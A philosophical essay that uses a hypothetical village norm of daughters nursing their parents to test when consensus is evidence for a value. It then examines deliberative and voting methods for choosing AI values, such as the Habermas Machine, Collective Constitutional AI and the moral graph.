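The philosopher Raymond Geuss offers a criterion that leaves more of the judgment to the people concerned. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), he examines the claim that a theory can free people by making them aware of hidden coercion. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes this aim from the book's opening pages. Geuss calls a belief "reflectively unacceptable" to people if they would give it up once they knew how they had come to hold it. To apply this to the twelve, a critic would reconstruct the history of their belief, tell them that history, and see whether they still held the belief.

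The history need not involve power. The villagers might believe that a local saint commanded daughters to nurse their parents, and then learn from an older manuscript that the saint had written "children" and a copyist had changed the word by mistake. If the villagers said that they had singled out daughters only because of the saint, and now saw no reason to, their earlier agreement would lose most of its weight.

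If they kept the belief, it would be harder to draw a conclusion, because a well-brought-up person and a thoroughly indoctrinated person would both say, "Of course my mother taught me this, and I'm grateful to her." People may also drop a good value because its history embarrasses them.

A reviewer of Geuss's book in The New York Review of Books reads Habermas as making a more demanding claim, that people's beliefs about which institutions are legitimate are delusive because people wrongly suppose they acquired them in free debate. By that standard, far too much would count as delusive, since nobody acquires their first values in free debate, which small children cannot take part in. Asking whether people would keep a value now seems more useful than asking whether they first adopted it for good reasons.

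Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, proposed a test that depends less on how people react. His "critical theory principle", in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005), holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. The test doesn't discount everything that powerful people teach. If a father uses his authority to teach his children not to hit each other, the lesson does nothing to justify his authority, so the test doesn't discount their agreement. It does discount his daughters' agreement that they owe him their working lives if he used his authority to teach them this, because the claim is his own.

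Williams thinks that justifications of women's disadvantage usually fail this test. Men's acceptance of them is easy to explain, and women's acceptance is "an easy case for the critical theory principle". He admits that it is generally difficult to decide what counts as "produced by" power. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, quotes a narrower version of the test from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*, in which people have no reason to go on accepting a moral claim if they learn that somebody's power is the *sole* reason they accept it.

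A daughter will usually have more than one reason. She might say that her parents fed and nursed her when she was helpless, and gratitude is a good reason no matter who taught it to her. But her brothers were once helpless too, so gratitude supports a duty that all the children owe. It doesn't explain why an unmarried daughter should carry out that duty alone. If only the men's authority explains that part, the twelve could keep their devotion and still lose their grounds for the norm.

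Aytac objects that the test also discounts acceptance that has nothing to do with domination. Some citizens may accept a state's account of its own authority because its power over *other* people has become part of who they are. Similarly, a brother may accept the norm because he thinks having a say over his sisters is part of being a man, although nobody forced him to think so. Aytac sees this as a fault in the test because Williams wanted to distinguish political rule from domination, and nobody dominates these citizens. The objection matters less when the question is what an agreement proves. The brother's acceptance comes from the arrangement he is supposed to be judging, so it is weak evidence for the arrangement whether or not anyone dominated him.

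The same circularity can make an institution look better than it is. Rossi points out in *Critical Responsiveness* that the fact that a power structure satisfies the values of the people under it doesn't by itself show that they have reason to support it, because they may have learned from the institution to value what it gives them.

### A bad origin does not make a value false

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of ideas about chemistry, but chemists later confirmed the structure by other means. Similarly, if a king teaches his subjects honesty to make them easier to tax, his motive doesn't make honesty a worse value.

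Geuss avoids the fallacy by treating a value's origin as evidence. A belief's origin in the experience of one class is "at best a more or less reliable indicator" that the belief presents that class's interest as everyone's. The critic still has to show that it does. *The Real World of Ideology* (McCarney, 1980) distinguishes the claim that ideas *serve* a class's interests from the claim that those interests *caused* the ideas. Neither claim implies that the ideas are false. The review of Geuss's book suggests that beliefs about the British monarchy might help to preserve injustice by drawing attention away from it, even if they are all true.

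If a witness admits taking money for his testimony against a defendant, the jury should ignore the testimony, but the admission doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, a suspicious origin can undermine an agreement's support for a norm without showing that the norm is invalid. In the model of a group discussion, even certainty that the group shared a distortion would only return the probability that the norm is valid to 0.50, its value before the vote. Lowering it further would require either a reason against the norm itself or evidence that such distortions usually accompany bad norms.

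The accusation of a genetic fallacy therefore protects a value less than it may seem to. Chemists had other evidence for the structure of benzene. But if the twelve's only ground for their norm is that it has always felt right to everyone, they lose that ground once a critic can explain the feeling without assuming that the norm *is* right. The norm might still be valid, but they would need a new reason to think so.

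A norm's history is sometimes part of its justification. Charles Barzun, a legal scholar, argues that origins are properly relevant to several kinds of legal reasoning, including reasoning by authority. If a rule binds us because a certain body enacted it, we need to know whether that body did. Similarly, if villagers defend the norm by saying "our grandmothers chose this freely," they make its origin relevant, and anyone may check what the grandmothers chose.

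Rossi and Argenton (2020), in *Property, Legitimacy, Ideology*, give an example of how history can undermine an argument without proving its conclusion false. Some libertarians defend capitalist states by asking whether such a state could arise without violating anyone's self-ownership. Rossi and Argenton use history and anthropology to argue that the everyday notion of private property this question relies on is itself a product of the state. If they are right, people cannot use that notion as independent support for the state, but it doesn't follow that private property is bad.

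### What people would have agreed to otherwise

Even if we knew that power had produced an agreement, we wouldn't know what people would have agreed to without it. Newey observes in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that people's willingness to accept a regime may be "an artefact of power". According to Newey, this is why Williams asks whether they would still have accepted it if nobody could use force against them.

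In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas (1976) asks how the members of a society would have interpreted their needs, and which norms they would have accepted, if they had decided how to organize their society through free argument and with adequate knowledge of its limits. A critic can compare the answer with existing norms to look for suppressed generalizable interests, which are interests that everyone could share but existing arrangements keep out of discussion.

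Suppose mill owners and workers bargain every year over how many hours the workers must spend in cotton dust. Even the owners might agree that nobody should have to breathe it, since their own sons work on the same floor, but the two sides are used to haggling and never discuss that possibility. Habermas accepts a compromise only if the parties have roughly equal power *and* their interests cannot be generalized. Otherwise he calls it a pseudo-compromise. He says that in older societies, an ideology more commonly presents an arrangement as good for everyone and discourages people from testing whether it is.

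For the village, his method would run roughly as follows:

- (1) Identify groups whose interests conflict or might conflict, such as daughters and sons.
- (2) Imagine an open dispute in which each group has to work out what it wants and defend it.
- (3) Assume that the interests that emerge are close to those the groups would express in a free discussion.
- (4) Argue the case on behalf of every group and see which norm they could all accept.

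A different norm emerging from the imagined discussion than the one the twelve accepted would count against their agreement. But the theorist has to guess the outcome of a discussion that never took place, and he may attribute his own opinions to the daughters. Habermas admits that an argument conducted on other people's behalf "can lead only to a hypothetical result". Only those people could confirm it directly, by having the discussion themselves.

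It is also unclear how much the theorist should change when he imagines it. If he leaves the daughters' devotion as it is, they will probably accept the norm again. If he takes their devotion away, they may reject it, but then he is consulting imaginary people who lack much of what the real daughters care about. He would have to remove only the distorted part of their devotion, so he must already know which part that is. Step (3) is also difficult because people in a bitter dispute often demand things they would be ashamed to defend in a calm discussion.

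The guess is more useful if it leads to a prediction. Habermas thinks observable conflicts can indirectly confirm such a guess. If the daughters have a suppressed interest in work of their own, the theorist would expect a sister to complain that she gave up a trade for nothing when her brother stops contributing his wages to the household. If she complains only about the money, and sisters in other families do the same, the theorist should doubt his guess.

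He can also look for evidence in how the village works now. Habermas discusses several suggestions by the German sociologist Claus Offe. One is to compare what an institution claims with what it does. If the villagers say that they ask the same sacrifice of every child, a critic can list what sons and daughters have actually given up. He must still show that the difference is systematic, because one family's case proves little. Offe also suggests comparing two societies to find out what each excludes, but warns that this won't reveal anything that both exclude. If the next village also keeps its unmarried daughters at home, the arrangement will seem unavoidable.

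### Spectators from elsewhere

The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith recommended looking at our own conduct as an impartial spectator at some distance would. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen uses this device to criticise what he calls closed impartiality, in which only members of a group count as its impartial judges. A closed procedure can correct for each member's selfishness but not for a prejudice that they all share. Sen prefers open impartiality, which also considers how things look to people far away. He doesn't suggest giving these people a vote, but thinks their views matter because they may notice something the group has missed.

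Habermas's rules for argument would let such people take part but don't require the participants to look for them. (D) doesn't require their agreement either, since a norm about nursing in one village hardly affects people on another continent.

Smith's own example was infanticide. Most Greek cities permitted parents to abandon newborn babies, and he noted that custom had made this seem so normal that Plato and Aristotle, whom he expected to know better, approved of it. Better discussion among Athenians might not have helped, since some of the best arguers in history were already taking part. Some foreigners did raise all their children, but people may know that foreigners live differently without learning from it. The Roman historian Tacitus reported that the Jews thought it wrong to kill an unwanted child in a passage that was hostile to their customs.

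To use this check, the twelve would have to ask people from elsewhere for their reasons, because disapproval alone would show only that customs differ. A visitor's objection would count against the agreement if she mentioned a loss that the twelve had overlooked and they then recognised it as a loss. For example, she might ask what happens to a fifty-five-year-old daughter when her parents die and she has no trade, savings or house. People can see that as a problem without valuing careers highly.

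Spectators may share the distortion, especially if their values have the same source. Consulting ten villages that learned their morals from one travelling preacher is not much better than consulting one. Spectators can also bring distortions of their own. A visitor from a city where people judge each other by their jobs may see every hour of nursing as a waste, and be unable to imagine anyone finding it satisfying.

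Critical theorists have had to ask this about themselves. Max Horkheimer was an earlier member of the Frankfurt School, the group of social theorists with whom Habermas began his career. In his introduction to *Legitimation Crisis*, McCarthy asks how Horkheimer could be sure that his idea of freedom was not just the outlook of one period or culture, or even of one class, alienated intellectuals. He thinks Horkheimer and his colleagues did not find a satisfactory answer.

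Williams suggests that anyone who claims to know better than earlier societies owes a "theory of error" that explains how those societies went wrong. The visitor should therefore be able to say why twelve attentive people missed the loss she noticed. The villagers may then ask whether something similar has happened to her. If she cannot explain how her own city came to rate paid work so highly, her judgment of the village deserves less confidence.

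### Separate forums

Unlike distant spectators, daughters live under the norm, but they have mostly discussed it with their fathers present. Nancy Fraser, an American political theorist, argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that members of subordinated groups often need their own places to work out what they think. She called these "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example was the American feminist movement, with its journals, bookshops, conferences and local meeting places, where women developed terms such as "sexism" and "the double shift" to describe their situation.

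Fraser was responding to Habermas's early history of the public sphere, his term for the places where private individuals discuss public affairs. Habermas had described the coffee houses and salons of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, where people were supposed to set aside differences of rank. Nearly all the participants were educated men who owned property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Habermas later accepted much of Fraser's point. He now speaks of many overlapping publics, whose boundaries must be open enough for ideas to pass between them.

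That openness matters because a separate forum is not enough by itself. In Fraser's account, people withdraw to such places to regroup and to prepare to address everyone else. The women who met at Cornell and named sexual harassment did both. The philosopher Sally Haslanger likewise describes a kind of critical theory that grew out of social movements, whose members criticise unjust practices that they take part in. This partly answers Gadamer, because a daughter who says "we have been making light of this" is speaking about herself and doesn't need an analyst's authority.

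In the village, the unmarried daughters could meet by themselves several times before the next general meeting. If they began to describe their lives in ways nobody had used in front of the men, and stood by those descriptions at the general meeting, the earlier agreement would look like much weaker evidence for the norm. If they still put devotion first after talking among themselves, that would be modest evidence for the norm. It would rule out embarrassment in front of their fathers as the explanation, but not their shared upbringing.

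Separate meetings can also create errors. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other, as the groups from Boulder and Colorado Springs did. A daughter who was content may also find it hard to say so among friends who have just come to see themselves as oppressed. Fraser acknowledged that some counterpublics are undemocratic and hostile to equality. So the daughters' new interpretation has to hold up when people who don't share it, including their mothers, question it.

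### A right to reopen the question

Since all these checks can miss a distortion, it helps if people can reopen the question later. Habermas regards every actual agreement as provisional, but an agreement can still be permanent in practice if nobody is entitled to reopen it. A standing right to do so would let one person, perhaps a daughter who has just turned eighteen, require the village to give its reasons again.

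Williams argues that once someone has questioned a hierarchy that puts people at a disadvantage, its defenders cannot justify it by pointing out that it exists, so the villagers would need a better reason than "We have always done it this way." If they had no other answer when challenged, that would count against the original agreement. It would also count against the agreement if each new generation of daughters challenged the norm and stopped only after years of living under it.

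A right of this kind doesn't ensure that anyone will use it well. New York State's constitution requires officials to ask voters every twenty years whether they want a convention to revise it, and in 2017 a large majority said no. They may have been satisfied with the constitution, or they may have feared what a convention would do. The twelve could likewise confirm their norm every ten years out of habit, and treat the number of confirmations as proof that it is valid.

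Reopening debate on a norm can also harm the people it protects. If villagers could demand a new debate every year on whether newcomers may use the well, the newcomers would never feel secure. A sensible rule might keep a protection in force while people discuss it, and require anyone who wants to discuss it again to bring a new reason or new experience. But that requirement could silence a daughter who feels that something is wrong and cannot yet say what. She might do better with a right to ask for a trial, in which the village suspends the norm for a time. A trial would let villagers experience life without the norm, which none of the discussions could do.

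### Three findings about the daughters

Suppose the village holds such a trial. For five years unmarried daughters may take paid work, and their brothers share the nursing. Then the daughters meet by themselves, hear everything anyone can discover about the norm's history, and vote in secret. All of them want to restore the norm, including two who became skilled joiners. They report that their parents became confused and frightened when the carer changed every week. The brothers had the same chance to become permanent carers, and the daughters, having tried both, prefer nursing to the brothers' duty of supporting the household for life. They add a condition that a daughter who gives up a trade must receive a share of the family's property.

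This would support the norm, because the people who bear its burdens accepted them after experiencing the alternative. It would also correct the assumption, made at the twelve's second meeting, that parents would do almost as well if the children took turns. A daughter born later would not have to be content with the norm, and she should still be able to reopen the question.

Now suppose instead that someone finds a chest of old letters and account books showing that sons and daughters took turns at nursing until sixty years ago. Then a quarry opened and paid good wages to anyone who could work there. Within a year the fathers and older sons agreed among themselves to keep those jobs for men, and asked the schoolmaster to teach the girls that a good daughter never leaves her parents. When today's daughters read the letters, they say they had always assumed that women chose to do the nursing,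 and they can think of no other reason why the duty should be theirs alone.

This finding would undermine the norm. The daughters give up the belief when they learn its history, as Geuss's criterion requires. The belief also fails Williams's test, because the men's authority produced the acceptance that was supposed to justify that authority. The letters alone would show only that the unanimous vote is not evidence for the norm. Once the daughters set the schoolmaster's lesson aside, the case against the norm is that sons owe as much gratitude as daughters do, but only daughters bear a heavy loss.

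Finally, suppose the village has no letters and holds no trial, but a researcher traces forty women who grew up there. Of the twenty who moved to the city, seventeen now think the norm is wrong, while all twenty who stayed think it is right. The women in the city may have discovered what devotion had hidden from them. Or they may have adopted their new neighbours' opinions, or left because they already disliked the norm. The researcher could rule out the last explanation if some of the women had moved for an unrelated reason, such as a fire that destroyed one street. If those women had changed their minds too, she would know that living in the city changes what people think of the norm, but not whether their new judgment was better than their old one.

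## Choosing values for AI systems by deliberation or vote

The villagers could at least trace the women who had moved away, but a company that trains an AI system has a larger task because the same system may advise daughters in thousands of places. It has to decide what the system should tell a woman who is considering leaving her job to nurse her parents. Some researchers want the public to make such decisions by deliberation or vote. Most of their proposals aim to settle disagreement fairly, and it is less clear how they would handle a value that hardly anyone disputes.

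### Fair principles instead of true ones

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at the AI company Google DeepMind, made an early case for basing the choice on agreement. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues roughly as follows:

- (1) We cannot work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because people may be mistaken.
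- (2) No existing moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth, and even someone who found the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone.
- (3) To build one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it, which could become a form of domination.
- (4) So we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, and for a fair way to choose them.

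Step (1) seems right, but it also counts against (4), because people who can be mistaken in what they do can also be mistaken in what they endorse. Gabriel partly allows for this. He thinks designers may have to build in limits on oppressive or harmful practices even where most of a society supports them, and this is one of his reasons for seeking principles with worldwide support. But people worldwide could also share a blind spot, so principles with that support could still be mistaken.

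In a footnote to *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) ask what we should say about technology design when society as a whole is in error, and how a society could keep its blind spots out of AI systems. They cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks certain institutions and social practices reduce the risk of systematic moral error, but they don't say which of these an AI developer should adopt.

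Gabriel has since put more weight on the process. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk that shares its title with an article he wrote with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticises two popular goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. He thinks both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and don't adequately address the need to justify the system's operation to the people it affects. He argues that AI systems should instead follow whatever principles result from fair processes. This is closer to a theory of legitimacy than to a test of moral rightness, because a fair process might entitle a company to train its system on a principle that is wrong.

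### How different procedures treat a shared value

In a hypothetical country, 97% of people rank family devotion above everything else, as the twelve do. The public there is choosing a rule for an AI assistant that advises young women about work.

Under a majority vote, the 97 get their way without having to give a reason. Gabriel discusses the difficulties of adding up preferences. Individuals' preferences are often inconsistent, and the economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that no voting rule can meet several reasonable conditions at once. But the difficulties Arrow studied don't arise when a majority ranks the options in the same order. Voting therefore works most smoothly when a shared value has already determined the outcome.

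An overlapping consensus requires more, because people with different outlooks must each have their own reason to accept the rule. Gabriel's main candidate is the doctrine of human rights, which has supporters in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. In the imagined country, believers might honour parents because God commands it and atheists because they feel grateful, so the rule about daughters could meet this requirement too. A list of human rights that included free choice of work might limit that rule. But Gabriel notes that rights not to be harmed have much wider support than rights to particular goods and services, so a consensus may leave out the right to choose one's work.

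People may also agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but interpreted them in substantially different ways. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

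In the kind of deliberated agreement Habermas has in mind, the three dissenters could ask the others for reasons, and one reasoned refusal would block the rule. This protects a minority better than a vote does, provided that the minority takes part. If three people in a hundred reject the value, a random group of twelve has a 69% chance of including none of them, and a random group of five has an 86% chance.

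Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society or their own moral beliefs. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up this idea, and notes that the public can evaluate principles more easily than a large set of choices about particular cases. Behind the veil, a brother would have to consider that he might be the daughter. This would make him more careful about her losses, but only those he recognises as losses. In the thought experiment he also forgets his devotion, which an experimenter cannot make a real person do by asking.

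### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to automate part of deliberation bears Habermas's name. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that acts as a go-between. The participants never talk to one another. The procedure has six steps:

- (1) About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
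- (2) One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
- (3) A second model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
- (4) A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions and selects the statements to show the group.
- (5) The participants rank these statements and write private criticisms of the winner.
- (6) The machine uses the criticisms to produce new statements, which the participants rank again before choosing between the first winner and the revised one.

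Altogether, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. Most came from an online platform for paid research. The non-profit Sortition Foundation recruited another 200 to match the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. These 200 met online for three weekly sessions in 2023.

In one experiment, each group saw one statement from the machine and one from a human mediator, who had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements in response to criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no clear difference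 in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

In three further sets of groups, participants chose the statement revised using their criticisms over the original about two-thirds of the time. To check that they didn't simply prefer whichever statement came last, the researchers gave another set of groups some new statements that took the criticisms into account and some that ignored them. Participants again preferred the ones that used their criticisms.

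Participants' own positions also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. This does not show that the groups had found better answers, because the study had no independent measure of which answers were correct.

The designers also checked whether the machine gave minority opinions too little weight. They converted opinions and statements into numbers that represent their meaning, and placed them on a line running from "agree" to "disagree". On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is good evidence that the machine did not just favour the majority. Still, people moved towards the majority somewhat more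 often than towards the minority.

Only 803 of the 1,047 discussions began with people on both sides. In the other 244, everyone started on the same side, as the twelve did, so the researchers had no minority whose weight they could measure. Even in a divided group, the line records only whether someone is for or against the proposal. Suppose half a group wants shorter prison sentences and half wants longer ones, but everyone assumes that prison is the only serious response to crime. That assumption wouldn't affect anyone's place on the line, so the machine could represent both halves perfectly and leave the assumption in place.

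### Whether this is discourse

Critics doubt that a system built to maximise endorsement conducts a discourse in Habermas's sense. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises two critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy as participants in communication, and that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine opinions already involves a view of what deliberation is for.

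Volpe's reading of Habermas is open to question, since Habermas holds that people who argue seriously expect to reach agreement. But they try to reach it by giving one another reasons, whereas the Habermas Machine selects the wording it predicts participants will like. A statement could win because it gives a convincing reason, or because it is well written, balanced or vague. The designers point out that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without fully agreeing with it, but the universalization principle (U) requires everyone to accept the norm itself.

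The participants also had no chance to answer one another. When the researchers had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions with no mediator, agreement did not increase. The designers reasonably conclude that mediation helped more than exposure to other views alone. But people reading five paragraphs aren't arguing with one another either, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with a real discussion.

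One participant also cannot veto a statement, since the voting rule may select one that somebody ranks last. This would be easy to change. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later defence of the approach, that a predecessor of the machine tried several ways of combining preferences, including, at one extreme, considering only the participant who disagreed most.

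But the private format has an advantage. A daughter who would be ashamed to mention the joiner's workshop in front of her father could write about it to the machine, and the others might read of it in a statement without knowing whose wish it was. The procedure could therefore remove what Habermas calls internal coercion, in the narrow sense of shame or fear. However, nobody could ask her a friendly question about it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the related criticism that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The designers agree that private mediation is a poor way to build trust and empathy.

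Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, calls most such tools "engineers' democracy", which produces better surveys rather than deliberation. He also objects to treating consensus as the only good outcome, since people may learn more from clarifying a conflict. I think his remark about surveys fairly describes the Habermas Machine, although few surveys let people criticise the summary of their answers and then show them a revised one.

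### Collective Constitutional AI

The Habermas Machine produced statements about British politics. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public for rules for AI. They built on constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges possible answers by a short list of written principles, called a constitution. Developers then use these judgments as training data. Anthropic's researchers had previously chosen the principles.

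In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), about 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and may add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Moderators removed some statements, such as duplicates and irrelevant ones.

Polis groups people who vote alike, and then looks for statements with support in every group. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, explain that this practice, known as bridging, favours broad support across different groups over the largest total number of votes. Roughly speaking, Polis multiplies the shares of each group that agree. The invented figures below show the effect in a population with one group of 800 people and another of 200:

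| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Agree overall | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should encourage people to put family first | 96% | 94% | 96% | 0.90 |
| The AI should put individual liberty before the common good | 85% | 20% | 72% | 0.17 |
| The AI should ask a daughter what work she wants | 30% | 35% | 31% | 0.11 |

The statement about liberty would pass easily in a majority vote. It fails under bridging because the small group dislikes it, which protects that group from being outvoted. But a value that both groups share does very well under either method, whether it is sound or distorted.

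The organisers found two groups that agreed about most statements. The statements that failed included one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and it put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and language, but the public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

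Klingefjord and colleagues, who propose a rival method, doubt that the participants had agreed on values. Their examples of statements that passed include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing." Someone who supports the second could mean almost anything by it. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* makes a similar criticism of the teams that answered OpenAI's call for democratic ways to guide AI. Most of them tried to produce general principles, but it is often unclear whether an answer upholds a principle, or what a system should do when two principles conflict.

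Bridging can mislead in two ways. People may support a vague statement for opposite reasons, which makes their agreement look greater than it is. Or they may agree because of a shared value that none of them has examined. A more precise statement would help with the first problem but might not affect the second.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find out what lies behind people's opinions. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and chose three divisive requests that a user might send to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose children were misbehaving. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in responding to the request, rather than asking for rules.

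Each interview produced a "values card", which describes what a person pays attention to when making a good choice in that situation. Someone who calls herself "pro-choice" might get a card about helping the girl decide without imposing an agenda on her. Someone who thinks the girl should follow a religious leader might get one about helping her find people with more life experience. One adviser could act on both cards, even though the slogans behind them conflict.

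Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for the situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one value to another that participants considered wiser in a given context. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people experts. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so the study measured participants' opinions of the process and not its effect on an AI system.

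They follow a 1977 essay by Taylor in defining values as criteria used in choice that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a quiet talk with an old friend needs the place to be open, but only the wish for closeness expresses something they cherish. The definition preserves Taylor's contrast between strong evaluation and ordinary wanting. They also use his idea that people can examine a value better once they have put it into words. Participants reported leaving the interview with a clearer idea of what was important to them.

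The definition leaves out part of Taylor's theory. For Taylor, a strongly valued good deserves our commitment whether or not we feel any, while the cards record what participants do care about. The cards also contain little about hypergoods, which people use to judge all their other values. The links resemble Taylor's account of moral progress, in which a change of view is a gain if it corrects an error. But Taylor would want to know what the error was. A vote that one value is wiser shows that people believe there was a gain, and they may believe it because they share a hypergood.

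If a similar chatbot interviewed the daughters, it might ask one of them about the last time she chose how to spend a free hour, and she might mention the workshop. This procedure is the most likely of the three to bring up something a participant had not thought relevant. But once her wish was on a card, eleven neighbours would compare it with a card about devotion and probably judge devotion wiser. They might all call the result fair, and she might agree.

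### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

The experiments described so far used language models that are now several generations old, and later projects have extended this work. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several parts of the world, who ranked answers to prompts on which people's values differ. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It found that people mostly agreed with the rules, and it changed some where they disagreed.

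Such agreement may arise because the rules are good, or because the company and the public share a mistaken value. People may also have become used to chatbots that follow such rules, and now expect any chatbot to behave that way. If so, their preferences have adapted to the product they are judging. A survey of people who had never used a chatbot would help to distinguish this explanation from the others.

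*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a way of deriving principles from people's reasons and values, not only from their choices between answers. It evaluates both the principles and the behaviour of a model trained on them. Two of its criteria are fairness and consensus, which it bases on Rawls's idea that a justifiable constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. A public whose shared values are distorted could still unanimously rate the principles highly on both criteria.

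*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator works much faster than a human one, but people still have to spend time reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting an AI representative deliberate on each person's behalf, which could bring in busy people whom ordinary meetings leave out. But a representative based only on what the daughter has already said about herself would have little basis for mentioning a wish she regards as a mood. It would also miss whatever she might have noticed about herself by listening to the others.

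In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues mainly reconsider their 2024 results and call for tests in larger and more diverse groups. The original experiments included one replication, in which a representative sample of 200 produced similar levels of endorsement and a similar rise in agreement. The researchers suspect that a single statement for a thousand people might be short and bland. They suggest having groups of ten agree first, then combining ten groups at a time, so that anyone can inspect the statements at each stage. Readers would be suspicious of a bland statement, but they would see nothing wrong with an informative one built on a shared prejudice.

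### Where a shared value could stay hidden

If 3% of people in Britain reject a value, a representative sample of 200, like the one that used the Habermas Machine, would include about six of them. In random groups of five, most of the six would be with four people who accept the value. They might still influence their group's statement by criticising it, but if the statement were about a different question, they would have no reason to mention the value. The organisers could learn more by also putting those six together, or by inviting people from countries where the value is unusual.

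People who distrust AI may not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups can be much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. The participants may then share an attitude to technology, and might choose rules for AI that the absentees would have objected to.

The wording of a question also settles some matters in advance. For the Habermas Machine, a language model generated candidate questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This is sensible when paying strangers to discuss politics, but some questions offend people because they challenge something everyone takes for granted. Similarly, asking people to write rules for a chatbot assumes that there should be a chatbot and that general rules are the way to govern it. Polis let participants contribute their own statements, so someone could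 have disputed these assumptions, but such a statement would still have needed support in every group to enter the constitution.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the assumption behind bridging, which is that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. For hidden value convergence, it matters how these people differ. Polis groups people by their votes on the statements they are shown, so a value that everyone shares does not separate them. Two groups may disagree about taxes, religion and free speech but have learned the same lesson about daughters from the same schoolbooks. Their agreement about daughters then has a common cause, and is weaker evidence for a norm than their other differences suggest.

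Revel and Pénigaud recommend treating the outputs of such systems as compasses, not as binding decisions. People could then reconsider even a statement that nearly everyone supports. But a company has to train its model on some principles, and a principle that shapes millions of answers has much the same effect whether it is called a compass or a binding decision.

Zaghouani wants a mediator to do more than maximise endorsement. In his proposal, which he has not yet tested, the system would choose the statement with the highest value of

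α · endorsement + β · coverage + γ · diversity − δ · erasure.

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it omits important criticisms. Before the discussion, facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree on an acceptable range for each of the four weights. The facilitators could then adjust the weights during the discussion, for example by giving diversity more weight in the early rounds. All these measures depend on what participants write. If none of the twelve participants writes about wanting work, omitting that wish would not count as erasure, and a statement praising devotion could get a perfect score.

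Another of his measures, the entropy of the clusters, may be more useful. It is high when opinions divide evenly among many clusters and zero when they all belong to one. A village with zero entropy might have a good norm, but an organiser who saw the figure before writing a consensus statement could look for outsiders first, or interview people about choices they had made instead of asking for their opinions.

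### Whether language models narrow opinion

The mediating model could add its own distortion. It drafts the statements, so participants cannot vote for an idea that never appears in a draft. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the original machine had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse, beyond preventing exact repetition. They add that the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who differ from those in its training data or who write in non-standard English.

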